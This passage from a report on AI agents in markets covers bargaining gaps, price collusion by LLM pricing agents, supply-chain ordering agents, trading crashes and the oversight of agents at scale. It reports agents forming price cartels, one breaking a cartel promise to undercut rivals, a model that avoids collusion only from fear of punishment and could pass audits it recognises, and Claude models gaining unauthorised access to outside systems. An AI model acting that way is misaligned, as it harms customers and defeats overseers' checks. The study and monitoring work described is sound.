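Some buyers also exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 to 3 per cent for the better models. Agents with large budgets got smaller discounts, and some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller what they could spend. Part of the difference in discounts is automatic, since a buyer with little money can only complete a deal at a low price. But because some agents overpaid after disclosing their budgets, it would have been worth some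 effort to hide Ines's €540 limit from the hotel.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with no human approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel to compare models. Its larger model, Opus, got about $4 more per item than the smaller Haiku, and participants often failed to notice the difference, as AI Insight Log's *Anthropic’s AI‑Powered Marketplace* reports. That is a large advantage, since the average deal was worth about $22. Even so, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*. The participants were colleagues trading items such as bicycles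 and ping-pong balls, and strangers would have had more reason to cheat.

#### Thousands of deals

Luck averages out over thousands of deals, leaving the stronger agent's advantage. Suppose one agent is better by one point per deal, while luck typically moves each result by 15 points (the standard deviation). The user with the better agent has a 53 per cent chance of being ahead after one deal and a 98 per cent chance after 1,000. A shopper who makes a few purchases a year can't tell whether their agent is weak, but a merchant with 1,000 sales a day can learn within a day which opening offer works best against a popular assistant. The assistant's provider can also learn from its users' deals, so a small seller that trades alone is again the most exposed.

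Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation" to develop, in which assistants bargain ever faster and more often to get their users better terms. They warn that it could widen the gap between users with good agents and those without.

Users could also tell their agents to bargain harder, and Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race that destroys the gains from trade. In the room example, suppose each user chooses between a moderate agent, which splits the gain equally but will settle for 30 per cent, and a tough one, which insists on 70. Against a moderate agent, a tough agent gets 24.5 points and another moderate agent would get 17.5, but two tough agents get nothing. If neither user can see the other's choice, neither can gain by changing strategy when each picks a tough agent 40 per cent of the time. Both agents are then tough in 16 per cent of negotiations, and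 those deals fail even though they would have benefited both sides.

### High prices without an agreement

Most shops set a price and don't haggle, but they increasingly use software to choose it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested two AI agents that sold competing products for 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and made no mention of cooperating. With a production cost of 1, each firm's sales were

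*q*₁ = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1),

and likewise for the second firm. Two firms that competed in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92.

GPT-4 agents settled on prices well above the competitive level. When their instructions added that lower prices usually sell more, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the instructions instead repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, prices were higher still, and some exceeded the monopoly price.

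The formula explains why high prices can last without a promise. At the monopoly price, each firm earns 33.75 a round. A firm that cut its price to 1.66 would earn about 41 in that round, but if its rival responded with competitive prices, each would earn only 22.29. One round of retaliation would wipe out the gain. The agents mentioned the danger of price wars in their notes. To test whether this affected the agents' behaviour, Fish and colleagues replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and its prices rose by about 0.04.

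In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Later work shows that such pricing is less robust than this suggests. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that similar agents priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The excess fell to 10 per cent when one agent was less patient than the other and to 7 per cent when one had less data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but pairing a large model with a smaller one did not, because one model's prices consistently followed the other's.

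How a shop connects the model to its prices also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every sale, so theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that set a price each round after reading their rival's full price history could still keep prices high. Agents that read summaries and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds moved their prices towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves.

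Field evidence is older and concerns simpler software. Hadfield and Koh cite a study of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing became common from 2017 and profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby.

#### When the agents can talk

Agents that can exchange messages sometimes fix prices openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which AI models manage vending machines for a year. In a July 2026 contest, the models paid $1.50 for each drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

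Newer models have not become steadily less prone to collusion. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in an earlier contest, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' verdict on its successor, Opus 4.8, was *Better Alignment, Worse Performance*. Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, though *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes this to fear of punishment rather than ethics. The later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Some models suspected that they were in a simulation, so the results may not carry over exactly to real shops.

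### Which weaknesses have shrunk

Agents have become much better at running shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small store in the company's office for about a month. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the agent. The Decoder reports that by December 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had made the business profitable, though people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors. TechFeed reports that in Vending-Bench's solo test, which starts with $500, Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average and Opus 5 with $11,182.

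| Weakness | Earlier result | Later or stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Losing money in a shop | Sonnet 3.7 made a loss | Sonnet 4 and 4.5 made a profit |
| Obeying manipulative listings | GPT-4o often sent them every payment | Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them |
| Losing to a stronger bargainer | Weak sellers accepted 9.5% less than DeepSeek-R1 | Haiku got about $4 less per item than Opus |
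| Pricing above the competitive level | GPT-4 did | GPT-5.2 still did |
| Fixing prices openly | Opus 4.6 did | Opus 4.8 declined, but Fable 5 did it often |

The comparisons are rough because only the GPT-5.2 result comes from a close repetition of an earlier test. In these comparisons, agents have improved most where a mistake harms their own user and least where the behaviour benefits the user at someone else's expense. This makes economic sense, because a user who is harmed will complain or switch to another provider, while a shopkeeper whose agent keeps prices high has no reason to complain.

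This partly supports the view that markets will adapt by themselves. Competition between providers will probably make agents less gullible and less likely to overspend, without new rules. Shops can also keep posting fixed prices, which make bargaining skill irrelevant. But competition won't stop agents from colluding on prices, since the sellers who choose the agents profit from it.

### Remedies and their weak points

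#### Auctions with equal budgets

An auction can replace haggling over the room. Each assistant submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. B bids 55, A bids 20, and B gets the room for 20 points. Neither gains by misstating what the room is worth to its user. If A bid more than 20, it might win and pay more than that value, and if it bid less, it might lose the room when it could have had it for under 20. A stronger assistant therefore has no advantage, as long as both assistants know what their users want.

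This works only if the 20 points go to someone other than A. If A received them, it could bid 54 and collect 54. The points could go into a shared fund, but then A's user gets little for giving up the room.

If two people bid for a hotel room with their own money, the richer one often wins even when the room matters less to them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget of points in a special currency, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Points spent on a room can't be spent on anything else, so bids reflect how much people care about it. But equal budgets don't allow for unequal needs, such as those of a wheelchair user who can stay in only one of the available hotels. One person with ten identities would also get ten budgets, so the scheme needs something like personhood credentials. And if users can sell points for cash, rich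 users will end up with more of them.

Bidders can also hold prices down together. Fish and colleagues tested pairs of agents in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below the item's value and earned an average of 11.5 per cent of that value. Those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 per cent.

#### Reputation

A reputation system records whether agents deliver what they promise, so that others can avoid the ones that don't. It deters cheating only if a good record is worth more than what an agent can gain by cheating. If an agent can make €100 by not delivering, and its operator can buy a new identity with good ratings for €5, the record doesn't protect customers. The cheap fake reviews in the blockchain registries show how low that price can be. Ratings are more reliable when each one requires proof of a completed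 purchase and they come from many unrelated customers.

Reputation could also strengthen cartels. Customers benefit when a seller breaks a promise to keep prices high, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending contest. A reputation system should therefore record promises to customers but never promises between competing sellers.

#### Audits for collusion

Competitors who agree on prices break the law in the United States and the EU, but sellers who only watch and match each other's prices generally don't. The agents in Fish and colleagues' test only watched and matched, so a prosecutor would struggle to find an agreement. Asking the model doesn't help either, because when Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the reply was no.

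An auditor can instead put a shop's pricing agent in a simulated market with known costs and demand, and calculate

(observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

A result of 0 means full competition and 1 monopoly pricing. GPT-5.2 would score about 0.7. Bichler and colleagues warn that checking the model and its instructions isn't enough, because the same technology can give different results in different set-ups. The auditor therefore has to test the whole system as the shop uses it, against several kinds of rival.

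Such an audit can fail if the agent recognises it. An agent that avoids collusion only because it expects a simulated punishment could pass and then collude in a real market. Regulators can also make collusion harder without having to prove that it happened. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting data-sharing between sellers and encouraging them to use different algorithms. These measures would be most useful in markets with only a few sellers. However, some shared data, such as public prices, helps customers compare offers.

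#### A duty of loyalty

A human agent normally owes loyalty to the person they represent. Software can't owe a duty, but the law could require an AI assistant's provider to put the user's interests first. The provider would then have to disclose commissions, keep the user's budget secret from sellers and never favour a shop because it pays the provider more. A regulator could check for such favouritism by sending the assistant identical requests when the provider's commissions differ and comparing the recommendations.

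A loyal agent can still be a weak bargainer. Loyalty also doesn't prevent price-fixing, because an agent that keeps a shop's prices high serves the shop well. The duty of loyalty would need a limit that forbids the provider from helping users break competition law.

#### Capable agents for everyone

Governments or charities could pay for capable assistants for people who can't afford them. At Fable 5.2's prices, a negotiation in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs $1.20. If a better agent saves a buyer 2 per cent, it pays for itself on purchases above $60. That suggests subsidising help with rent, cars and debts rather than groceries.

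Zhu and colleagues' results imply that the same money might do more for small sellers, who lost more by using weak agents. But equal access to a model doesn't guarantee equal results, because a large company can add private sales data and run many more negotiations. When the stakes are small, requiring one posted price for all customers may be cheaper and fairer than supplying everyone with a good bargaining agent.

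### Checks for a market of agents

A regulator or large marketplace could test agents in simulation and then repeat the checks on real transactions. The thresholds are illustrative.

- Given three offers of clearly different value, an assistant picks the best one in at least 95 of 100 trials, whatever order they arrive in.
- Adding false awards, warnings or hidden instructions to a listing raises its share of sales by no more than one percentage point.
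- For the same goods, users of a free assistant get prices within 1 per cent of those that users of the most expensive one get, both when buying and when selling.
- Pricing agents, set up as real shops use them, score no more than 0.1 on the collusion measure.
- A change in a provider's commission doesn't change what its assistant recommends.

The best assistants could probably come close to passing the manipulation check now. The agents in Project Deal would have failed the equal-prices check by a wide margin, and GPT-5.2 exceeded the collusion limit by a factor of about seven. A marketplace can fix unequal prices by posting prices, but it has less reason to prevent collusion if it earns a percentage of every sale.

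## Keeping errors from spreading through supply chains and markets

An agent can bargain well, stay within its authority and obey the law, and still help cause a shortage or a crash. Companies in a supply chain and traders in a market react to what others have just done, and a reaction that suits one of them can grow into a large error as several others react in turn. This is clearest in supply chains, because the arithmetic is simple and researchers have run experiments on it for decades.

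### How a small rise in sales grows

The bullwhip effect occurs when orders swing more widely as they pass up a supply chain from shop to factory. Chen, Drezner and colleagues write in *The Bullwhip Effect* that executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name. Families bought the company's Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated more.

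Swings in orders can grow as they pass up a supply chain even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a shop usually sells 100 kettles a week and waits two weeks for a delivery. It forecasts sales by averaging the last four weeks, and aims to have two weeks' forecast sales in stock or on the way. One week it sells 140. The average rises by 10 and the stock target by 20, so the shop orders 160 kettles, 140 to replace the ones it sold and 20 to reach the new target. Sales then return to 100, and when the busy week drops out of the average four weeks later, the shop orders only 80. If the wholesaler and its supplier use the same method, the shop's extra 60 kettles lead the wholesaler to order an extra 90 and the supplier an extra 135.

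Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out the general result. Let *L* be the lead time (the wait for a delivery) and *p* the number of periods in the average. Each order then equals

(1 + *L*/*p*) × latest demand − (*L*/*p*) × the demand that drops out of the average.

If demand in each period is independent of the rest, the variance of orders (their average squared distance from the mean) is (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² times the variance of demand, or

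1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

This is a minimum, because many shops also adjust their safety stock as their forecasts get better or worse. With *L* = 2 and *p* = 4, as in the kettle shop, the minimum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

If three such companies each forecast from the orders they receive, the variance grows 2.5 times at each stage and reaches 2.5³, or 15.6, times that of customer demand. If the shop shares its sales figures and all three companies forecast from those, the formula uses their combined lead time, *L* = 6, and the variance is 1 + 3 + 4.5 = 8.5 times that of customer demand. Sharing data therefore removes nearly half of the variance, but much of the amplification remains even when every company has the same facts and uses the same method.

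A longer average helps more. With *p* = 12, three companies that share nothing reach only 2.7, but they all respond slowly when demand really changes.

The formula also gives a reason to be careful with agents that can reorder at any moment. Suppose an agent takes over the kettle orders and places them daily instead of weekly, but still averages the last four observations. The two-week wait is now 14 periods instead of 2, and the agent's orders vary 32.5 times as much as daily sales. Ordering more often increases the variation here unless the agent also averages sales over a longer period.

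The model assumes that companies can return unwanted stock for free. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference. The model covers two of the five causes they list, forecasting and lead times, but not ordering in batches, ordering extra when a shortage looms, or price promotions.

### AI agents in the beer game

Researchers usually study the bullwhip effect with the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and decide each week how much to order from the next company up the chain. Storing unsold beer and leaving orders unfilled both cost money. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. People often do badly because they overlook beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again.

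In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents and compared them with more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Agents running on older models had roughly twice the students' costs. Costs were 33 per cent below the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77 per cent below with Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. With a spending cap and shared data, the best set-up had costs 80 per cent below the students'. Earlier research found that managers play about as well as students.

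Costs varied widely between runs, even though Long and colleagues repeated the game 30 times with identical demand and instructions. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst run. The spread in orders between runs was small at the retailer and grew towards the factory and from week to week. It persisted when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents themselves must have created it. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Having the model answer each question 100 times and using the most common answer did not help. That suggests the models lack a stable method for ordering, since this would have removed occasional mistakes.

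*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that teams of identical agents produced the bullwhip effect, but with much lower order variance than people. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found a more severe effect in a small pilot with three inexpensive models, where orders at the top of the chain varied 13 to 179 times as much as customer demand. The agents often ordered nothing for several periods and then a large batch, although placing an order cost nothing. When Amar reran one game with the same demand, the top company's ratio rose from 8 to 134, so the pilot can't be used to compare the models.

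Amar also noticed that the simulation had recorded some failed calls to a model as decisions to order nothing. A real company could make the same mistake. If a busy server caused a call to fail, the company's supplier would see demand drop to zero for a week and then return at twice the usual level.

#### A formula is a harder opponent than a student

Companies can also automate their orders with a formula that tops stock up to a fixed level, as many already do. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) compared four current models with such a formula in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. In normal weather, supply chains run by the models cost between 4 and 77 per cent more than those run by the formula. All four models still beat a rule that imitates how people order, which fits the results against students.

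The main experiment added a port between an overseas factory and an importer, which supplied a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11 every company received a warning that a typhoon had a 50 per cent chance of closing the port. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30. If the port closed, it was closed from day 17 to day 19. Only orders the importer placed by day 12 could get through the port before day 17.

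The best response Joo and colleagues tested was for the importer alone to raise its stock target by just three units, half of the expected shortage, under the first warning. This saved the chain 6.3 on average, about a ninth of the typhoon's expected cost to it. GPT-6.1 Terra ordered about as much extra as a formula that covered the full expected shortage. GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered roughly two to four times that much. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, though the port didn't supply them directly.

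The warning raised average costs in all four chains, by 17 to 169. For the two Claude models, costs rose in all ten demand patterns tested. The increases for the two GPT models were small enough to be due to chance.

Sonnet's chain had the worst trouble. Its retailer ordered slightly more than usual in case the port closed, which seemed prudent, but its wholesaler also ordered more and used up the importer's stock just before the port shut. The importer's backlog tripled. Sonnet's agents also took little account of goods already on the way, a weakness people share in the beer game.

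Joo and colleagues used a low reasoning setting and one wording of the instructions, so better results may be possible. For now, a company would be sensible to let a formula set routine quantities and give the agent work that formulas can't do, such as reading a supplier's email about a delay.

#### Why each company's own training may not help

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated beer games. When one shared model learned from the results of all four roles, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. But when they trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training.

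This result casts some doubt on the view that companies will solve the problem by themselves. A retailer has a strong incentive to improve its own agent, but real supply chains consist of separate firms that don't show each other their costs. The result comes from one small model in one game, and a large manufacturer may be able to insist on shared data. Still, the finding suggests that competition improves the whole chain less reliably than it improves each company's agent.

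### What procurement agents do today

Companies already use automated negotiation on a large scale. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, the shipping company Maersk used it for $1 billion of yearly spending and saved 7 to 8 per cent compared with negotiating by hand. Walmart International used it for more than $7 billion. Much of this spending went through online auctions, which need no AI agent. For smaller suppliers, both companies used AI chatbots, which can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Walmart saved 7 to 10 per cent on average with them. Buyers decided in advance which trade-offs the chatbot could offer, such as faster payment for a discount. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Vodafone also uses such agents and that the agents' terms are binding.

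These savings are good evidence that agents can get better prices, but hardly any evidence about the bullwhip effect, because the chatbots settle contract terms, while the problems in the experiments came from agents that decided how much to order each day.

Some companies match an agent's freedom to the risk. Darden Ideas to Action, a business school publication, describes an electronics manufacturer that sorted 60,000 purchasing transactions into four tiers. Software handles low-value purchases automatically, agents handle standard mid-value ones, and people handle exceptions. The company plans to expand its use of AI step by step in the remaining tier, which covers expensive or complicated purchases. Tiers like these work well against a single bad purchase but less well against the bullwhip effect, because an agent could double a thousand small orders without any of them leaving the lowest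 tier.

### Two failures in automated share trading

Financial markets have relied on fast automated trading for much longer than supply chains have. Two well-documented failures in those markets show that errors can unfold in very different ways.

On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, a US fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This is sensible on most days because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But according to the two US market regulators, fast trading firms were mostly passing the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

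A simplified calculation shows how this can run away. If other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each of the program's contracts *n* times, then

volume next minute = *B* + 0.09 × (1 + *n*) × volume this minute.

With five resales, volume settles at about 2.2 times *B*. With more than ten, it grows without limit.

The Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 per cent at its lowest point. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices stopped falling and began to recover. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a short time before, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The cause remains in dispute. The futures exchange rejected the emphasis on the fund's program, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day.

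Knight Capital, one of the largest US share traders, lost over $460 million because of an error inside the firm on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new order-routing software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and that day's orders activated it. The old code no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

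Staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss and needed a $400 million rescue within days. Existing rules make whoever sends an order pay for it, and they worked in the sense that they kept most of the loss at one firm. An error that bankrupts one careless firm is less dangerous than one that spreads through many careful firms.

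### Will AI traders move together?

Herding can mean that traders copy one another, or that they act alike because they use the same information and the same method. Remedies for copying, such as hiding other people's trades, do nothing about the second kind of herding.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents copy others less than people do. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, had language models take part in classic herding experiments, where each player gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier players chose. The models relied mostly on their own hints, while people more often followed the crowd. The models could still herd when instructed to maximise profit if following the crowd was the best way to do so.

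Acting alike is harder to rule out. Imagine 1,000 funds that each decide whether to buy or sell $10 million of shares.

| How the funds decide | Typical size of the combined order |
|---|---|
| Each one independently | $0.3 billion |
| All with the same model | $10 billion |
| Divided equally among four unrelated models | $5 billion |
| Divided equally among 100 unrelated models | $1 billion |

Going from one model to four only halves the combined order. Real funds using the same model would give it different data and instructions, which would make their orders less alike. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they are less independent than the table assumes.

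*Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank is simulating AI agents in trading, focusing on herding that could worsen a sell-off. The April report gives no results. The Bank's financial policy committee said the same month that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that threaten the whole system, but warned that this could change fast.

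The markets that agents would join already have some of the conditions for a joint sell-off. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, the same committee warned that similar bets on rising prices and increased borrowing by hedge funds could deepen a fall in AI-related shares.

The International Monetary Fund's Tobias Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, told central bankers in June that agents trading with one another may increase systemic risk and encourage the kind of collusion seen in simulated shops. Adrian expects supervisors to struggle to detect such behaviour because strategies may change quickly and be hard to interpret. This warning is informed but not supported by data. Adrian also warns, more specifically, that AI could bring fast automated trading to markets such as private credit, which lack the safeguards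 that stock exchanges have.

#### An imagined cascade

Errors could also cross from one industry to another. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional disaster in July 2028. A bug disables a large cloud company, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud companies mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Firms switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. Meanwhile, small investors' trading agents try to profit from the confusion.

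The story is invented and is not evidence of how likely such an event is. Several of its steps could happen only if a safeguard were missing, such as if a utility let an agent cut power to a city by itself. It does show a gap in responsibility, because a stock exchange can pause its own trading but has no control over the cloud companies or the power grid.

### Safeguards and their price

No single safeguard would have worked in all three of the best-documented cases.

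| Safeguard | Flash crash | Knight Capital | Simulated typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A five-second pause stopped the fall in futures | Little help, as most prices moved too slowly to trigger one | Blocking sudden jumps in orders would have reduced the excess |
| Position limit | Little help, as the fund was reducing its risk | Could have stopped the trading early if software had enforced it | Limits on the retailer and wholesaler would probably have left the importer more stock |
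| Different models | Might have kept more automated buyers in the market | No help | Untested, as each chain used one model throughout |
| Spare stock or cash | Helped buyers return after the pause | Knight had too little | Helped only at the importer, in small amounts |
| Delay before orders take effect | The pause was a short delay | Would have given staff time to read the emails | Harmful, as late orders miss the port |

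#### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity when a set limit is crossed. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent usually ends trading for the day. The drawback is that anyone who urgently needs to sell has to wait.

Halts can also cause the panic they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. Investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. On the fourth day the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator abandoned the scheme. Halts on single shares can make it hard to price funds that hold those shares. This happened on 24 August 2015, when US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 such halts.

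Adrian doubts that circuit breakers would work as well where trading is private or scattered among many dealers. A supply chain is an extreme case of this, because it has no exchange that could stop everyone at once. Each company can still make its own software hold any order more than, say, 50 per cent above normal. (Whether a supervisor should be able to halt agents directly is a question for the next section.)

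#### Position limits and spending caps

A position limit restricts how much of an asset one trader may hold. A spending cap similarly restricts how much a purchasing agent may spend, and a company could add one to any model in an afternoon. Long and colleagues capped spending in the beer game at twice total customer demand. For Qwen-3 4B without extra training, the cap cut average costs by 22 per cent and the cost of the worst run by 45 per cent, and it halved the variation between runs.

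The cap is easy to set in a game whose designer knows the demand, but a real company has to guess, and a cap based on last year's sales would stop an agent from restocking during a genuine surge. Limits also fail when the danger comes from many small positions. Each of the 1,000 funds in the example could be well within a $20 million limit while their combined order was still $10 billion.

#### Different models

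A cap on the share of trading that any one model may guide would address that problem directly. But it would force some firms to use a worse model, and regulators would need to know which model each firm uses. Few firms publish this, and counting brand names would be misleading because several products can run on the same model. A regulator would do better to give each firm's agent the same news and measure how often their trades match.

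Diversity doesn't protect against a fault inside one firm, and it may create new misunderstandings between agents. In the imagined cloud cascade, much of the trouble comes from differences in how each industry's agents behave.

#### Spare stock

Spare stock protects a company from any interruption, including ones nobody predicted. In Joo and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 habitually held more stock than the formula did. When the port closed without warning, costs rose by only 15 in Opus 5.5's chain, compared with 55 in the formula's. But in normal weather, Opus 5.5's chain cost about 258 more than the formula's. Holding that much stock would pay only if closures were far more common or far more damaging.

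When and where companies add stock matters as much as how much they add. When every company in the formula-run chain added enough to cover the full expected shortage, the warning raised costs by 63. When only the importer did, the chain about broke even. Spare stock therefore works best if companies build it in quiet times, because a rush to build it after a warning is another shock. Spare cash plays the same role in finance, where funds that all try to raise it at once have to sell at the same time.

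#### Delays

A delay between an agent's decision and its effect gives people or other software time to catch an error. It also makes the agent economy less permeable, in the sense used by Tomašev and colleagues. In share trading, the drawbacks of a delay can be tiny. Some economists propose matching orders in batches, perhaps ten times a second, which would remove most of the reward for being fastest and hardly affect a pension fund.

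In supply chains, however, delay is one of the causes of the bullwhip effect. If each of the three companies in the earlier example held every order for one more week, *L* would rise from 2 to 3, and the variance at the top of the chain would rise from 15.6 to 47.6 times that of customer demand. A company should therefore delay only unusual orders and let ordinary ones through at once. Even this rule fails when an emergency order really is urgent, as the importer's orders were on days 11 and 12.

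### Testing for knock-on failures

Testing each agent alone would miss most of these problems, so the tests have to involve several at once. The thresholds are illustrative.

- In 30 simulations with the same customer demand, the supply chain's most expensive run costs no more than 1.5 times the average.
- A false alarm about a port closure raises the chain's costs no more than it would if a simple stock formula placed the orders.
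- When testers plant a fault like Knight's in a copy of a firm's trading system, software stops the orders before the firm exceeds its limit, without any action by staff.
- When 20 firms' trading agents receive the same false headline, their combined sales in the next ten minutes stay below 5 per cent of normal trading for that period.
- When one market halts, agents don't cause a second halt by moving their orders to another.

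Qwen-3 4B would fail the first check as released, at 1.8 times the average, but pass after the shared training, at 1.4 times. All four models in the typhoon experiment would fail the second. A well-run trading firm should pass the third because US rules have required automatic limits of this kind since 2011, though Knight was subject to those rules too. No firm can on its own run the last two checks, which require access to many competitors' agents. The Bank of England's simulations come closest to these checks, but a simulation can reveal herding among real firms only if it includes the models and instructions those firms use.

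## Supervising agents that act faster than people can review

Simulations can show in advance how agents might fail, but someone also has to monitor the agents at work. The simplest method is a human in the loop, where a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each take 50 actions a day, and each check takes 30 seconds. Checking every action would take about 4,170 hours a day, which would require about 520 full-time reviewers. If only 1 per cent of actions go to people, about five reviewers are enough, but they can stop a harmful action only if it is among those selected for review.

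### Choosing the 1 per cent

Suppose 50 of the day's 500,000 actions are harmful. A random 1 per cent sample would contain, on average, one harmful action every two days. Checking the largest payments would catch more of the expensive errors, but it would miss harmful actions that involve no money, such as a false report to the police.

An automated monitor can direct reviewers to many more of the harmful actions. If it flags 45 of the 50 harmful actions along with 4,955 harmless ones, it fills the day for the same five reviewers. Each reviewer sees about 1,000 flags, of which nine are real. After a hundred false alarms in a row, people tend to approve the next item without reading it. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, so they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures to test whether screeners notice them. A company could likewise plant harmful-looking actions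 in its reviewers' queue.

Planted cases also help measure what the monitor misses, which is hard to do by sampling. In this example, the monitor misses five harmful actions a day. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random unflagged actions every day would find one of them about every 99 days.

The 30-second estimate is also optimistic, because that may be enough time to approve a taxi fare but not a supply contract. At five minutes a check, the company would need 5,200 reviewers to read everything. Human approval makes most sense for a few decisions that are expensive, hard to reverse and slow enough to allow careful thought.

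### Tiered oversight

Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing oversight into three tiers. In the first, AI monitors watch activity as it happens, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider danger. In the second, automated systems place temporary holds on suspicious transactions or accounts and collect the relevant data. In the third, human experts judge only unusually complex, novel or important cases.

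If an agent at the pump maker Alder ordered 40,000 bearings instead of the usual 400, a monitor would flag the unusual size. A second system would hold the order and gather the agent's instructions and the current stock level, and a buyer would then decide whether to approve it. An hour's delay would hardly matter for goods that take days to arrive.

AI companies already use parts of this design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model under test aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

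Anthropic has also used tiers to search old records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which record what a model did and wrote. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending 30 seconds on each of those would have needed more than 40 years.

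The same search shows how tiers can fail. Even an excellent monitor can miss an incident if nobody gives it the right records. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it did not cover a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for outside reviewers. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

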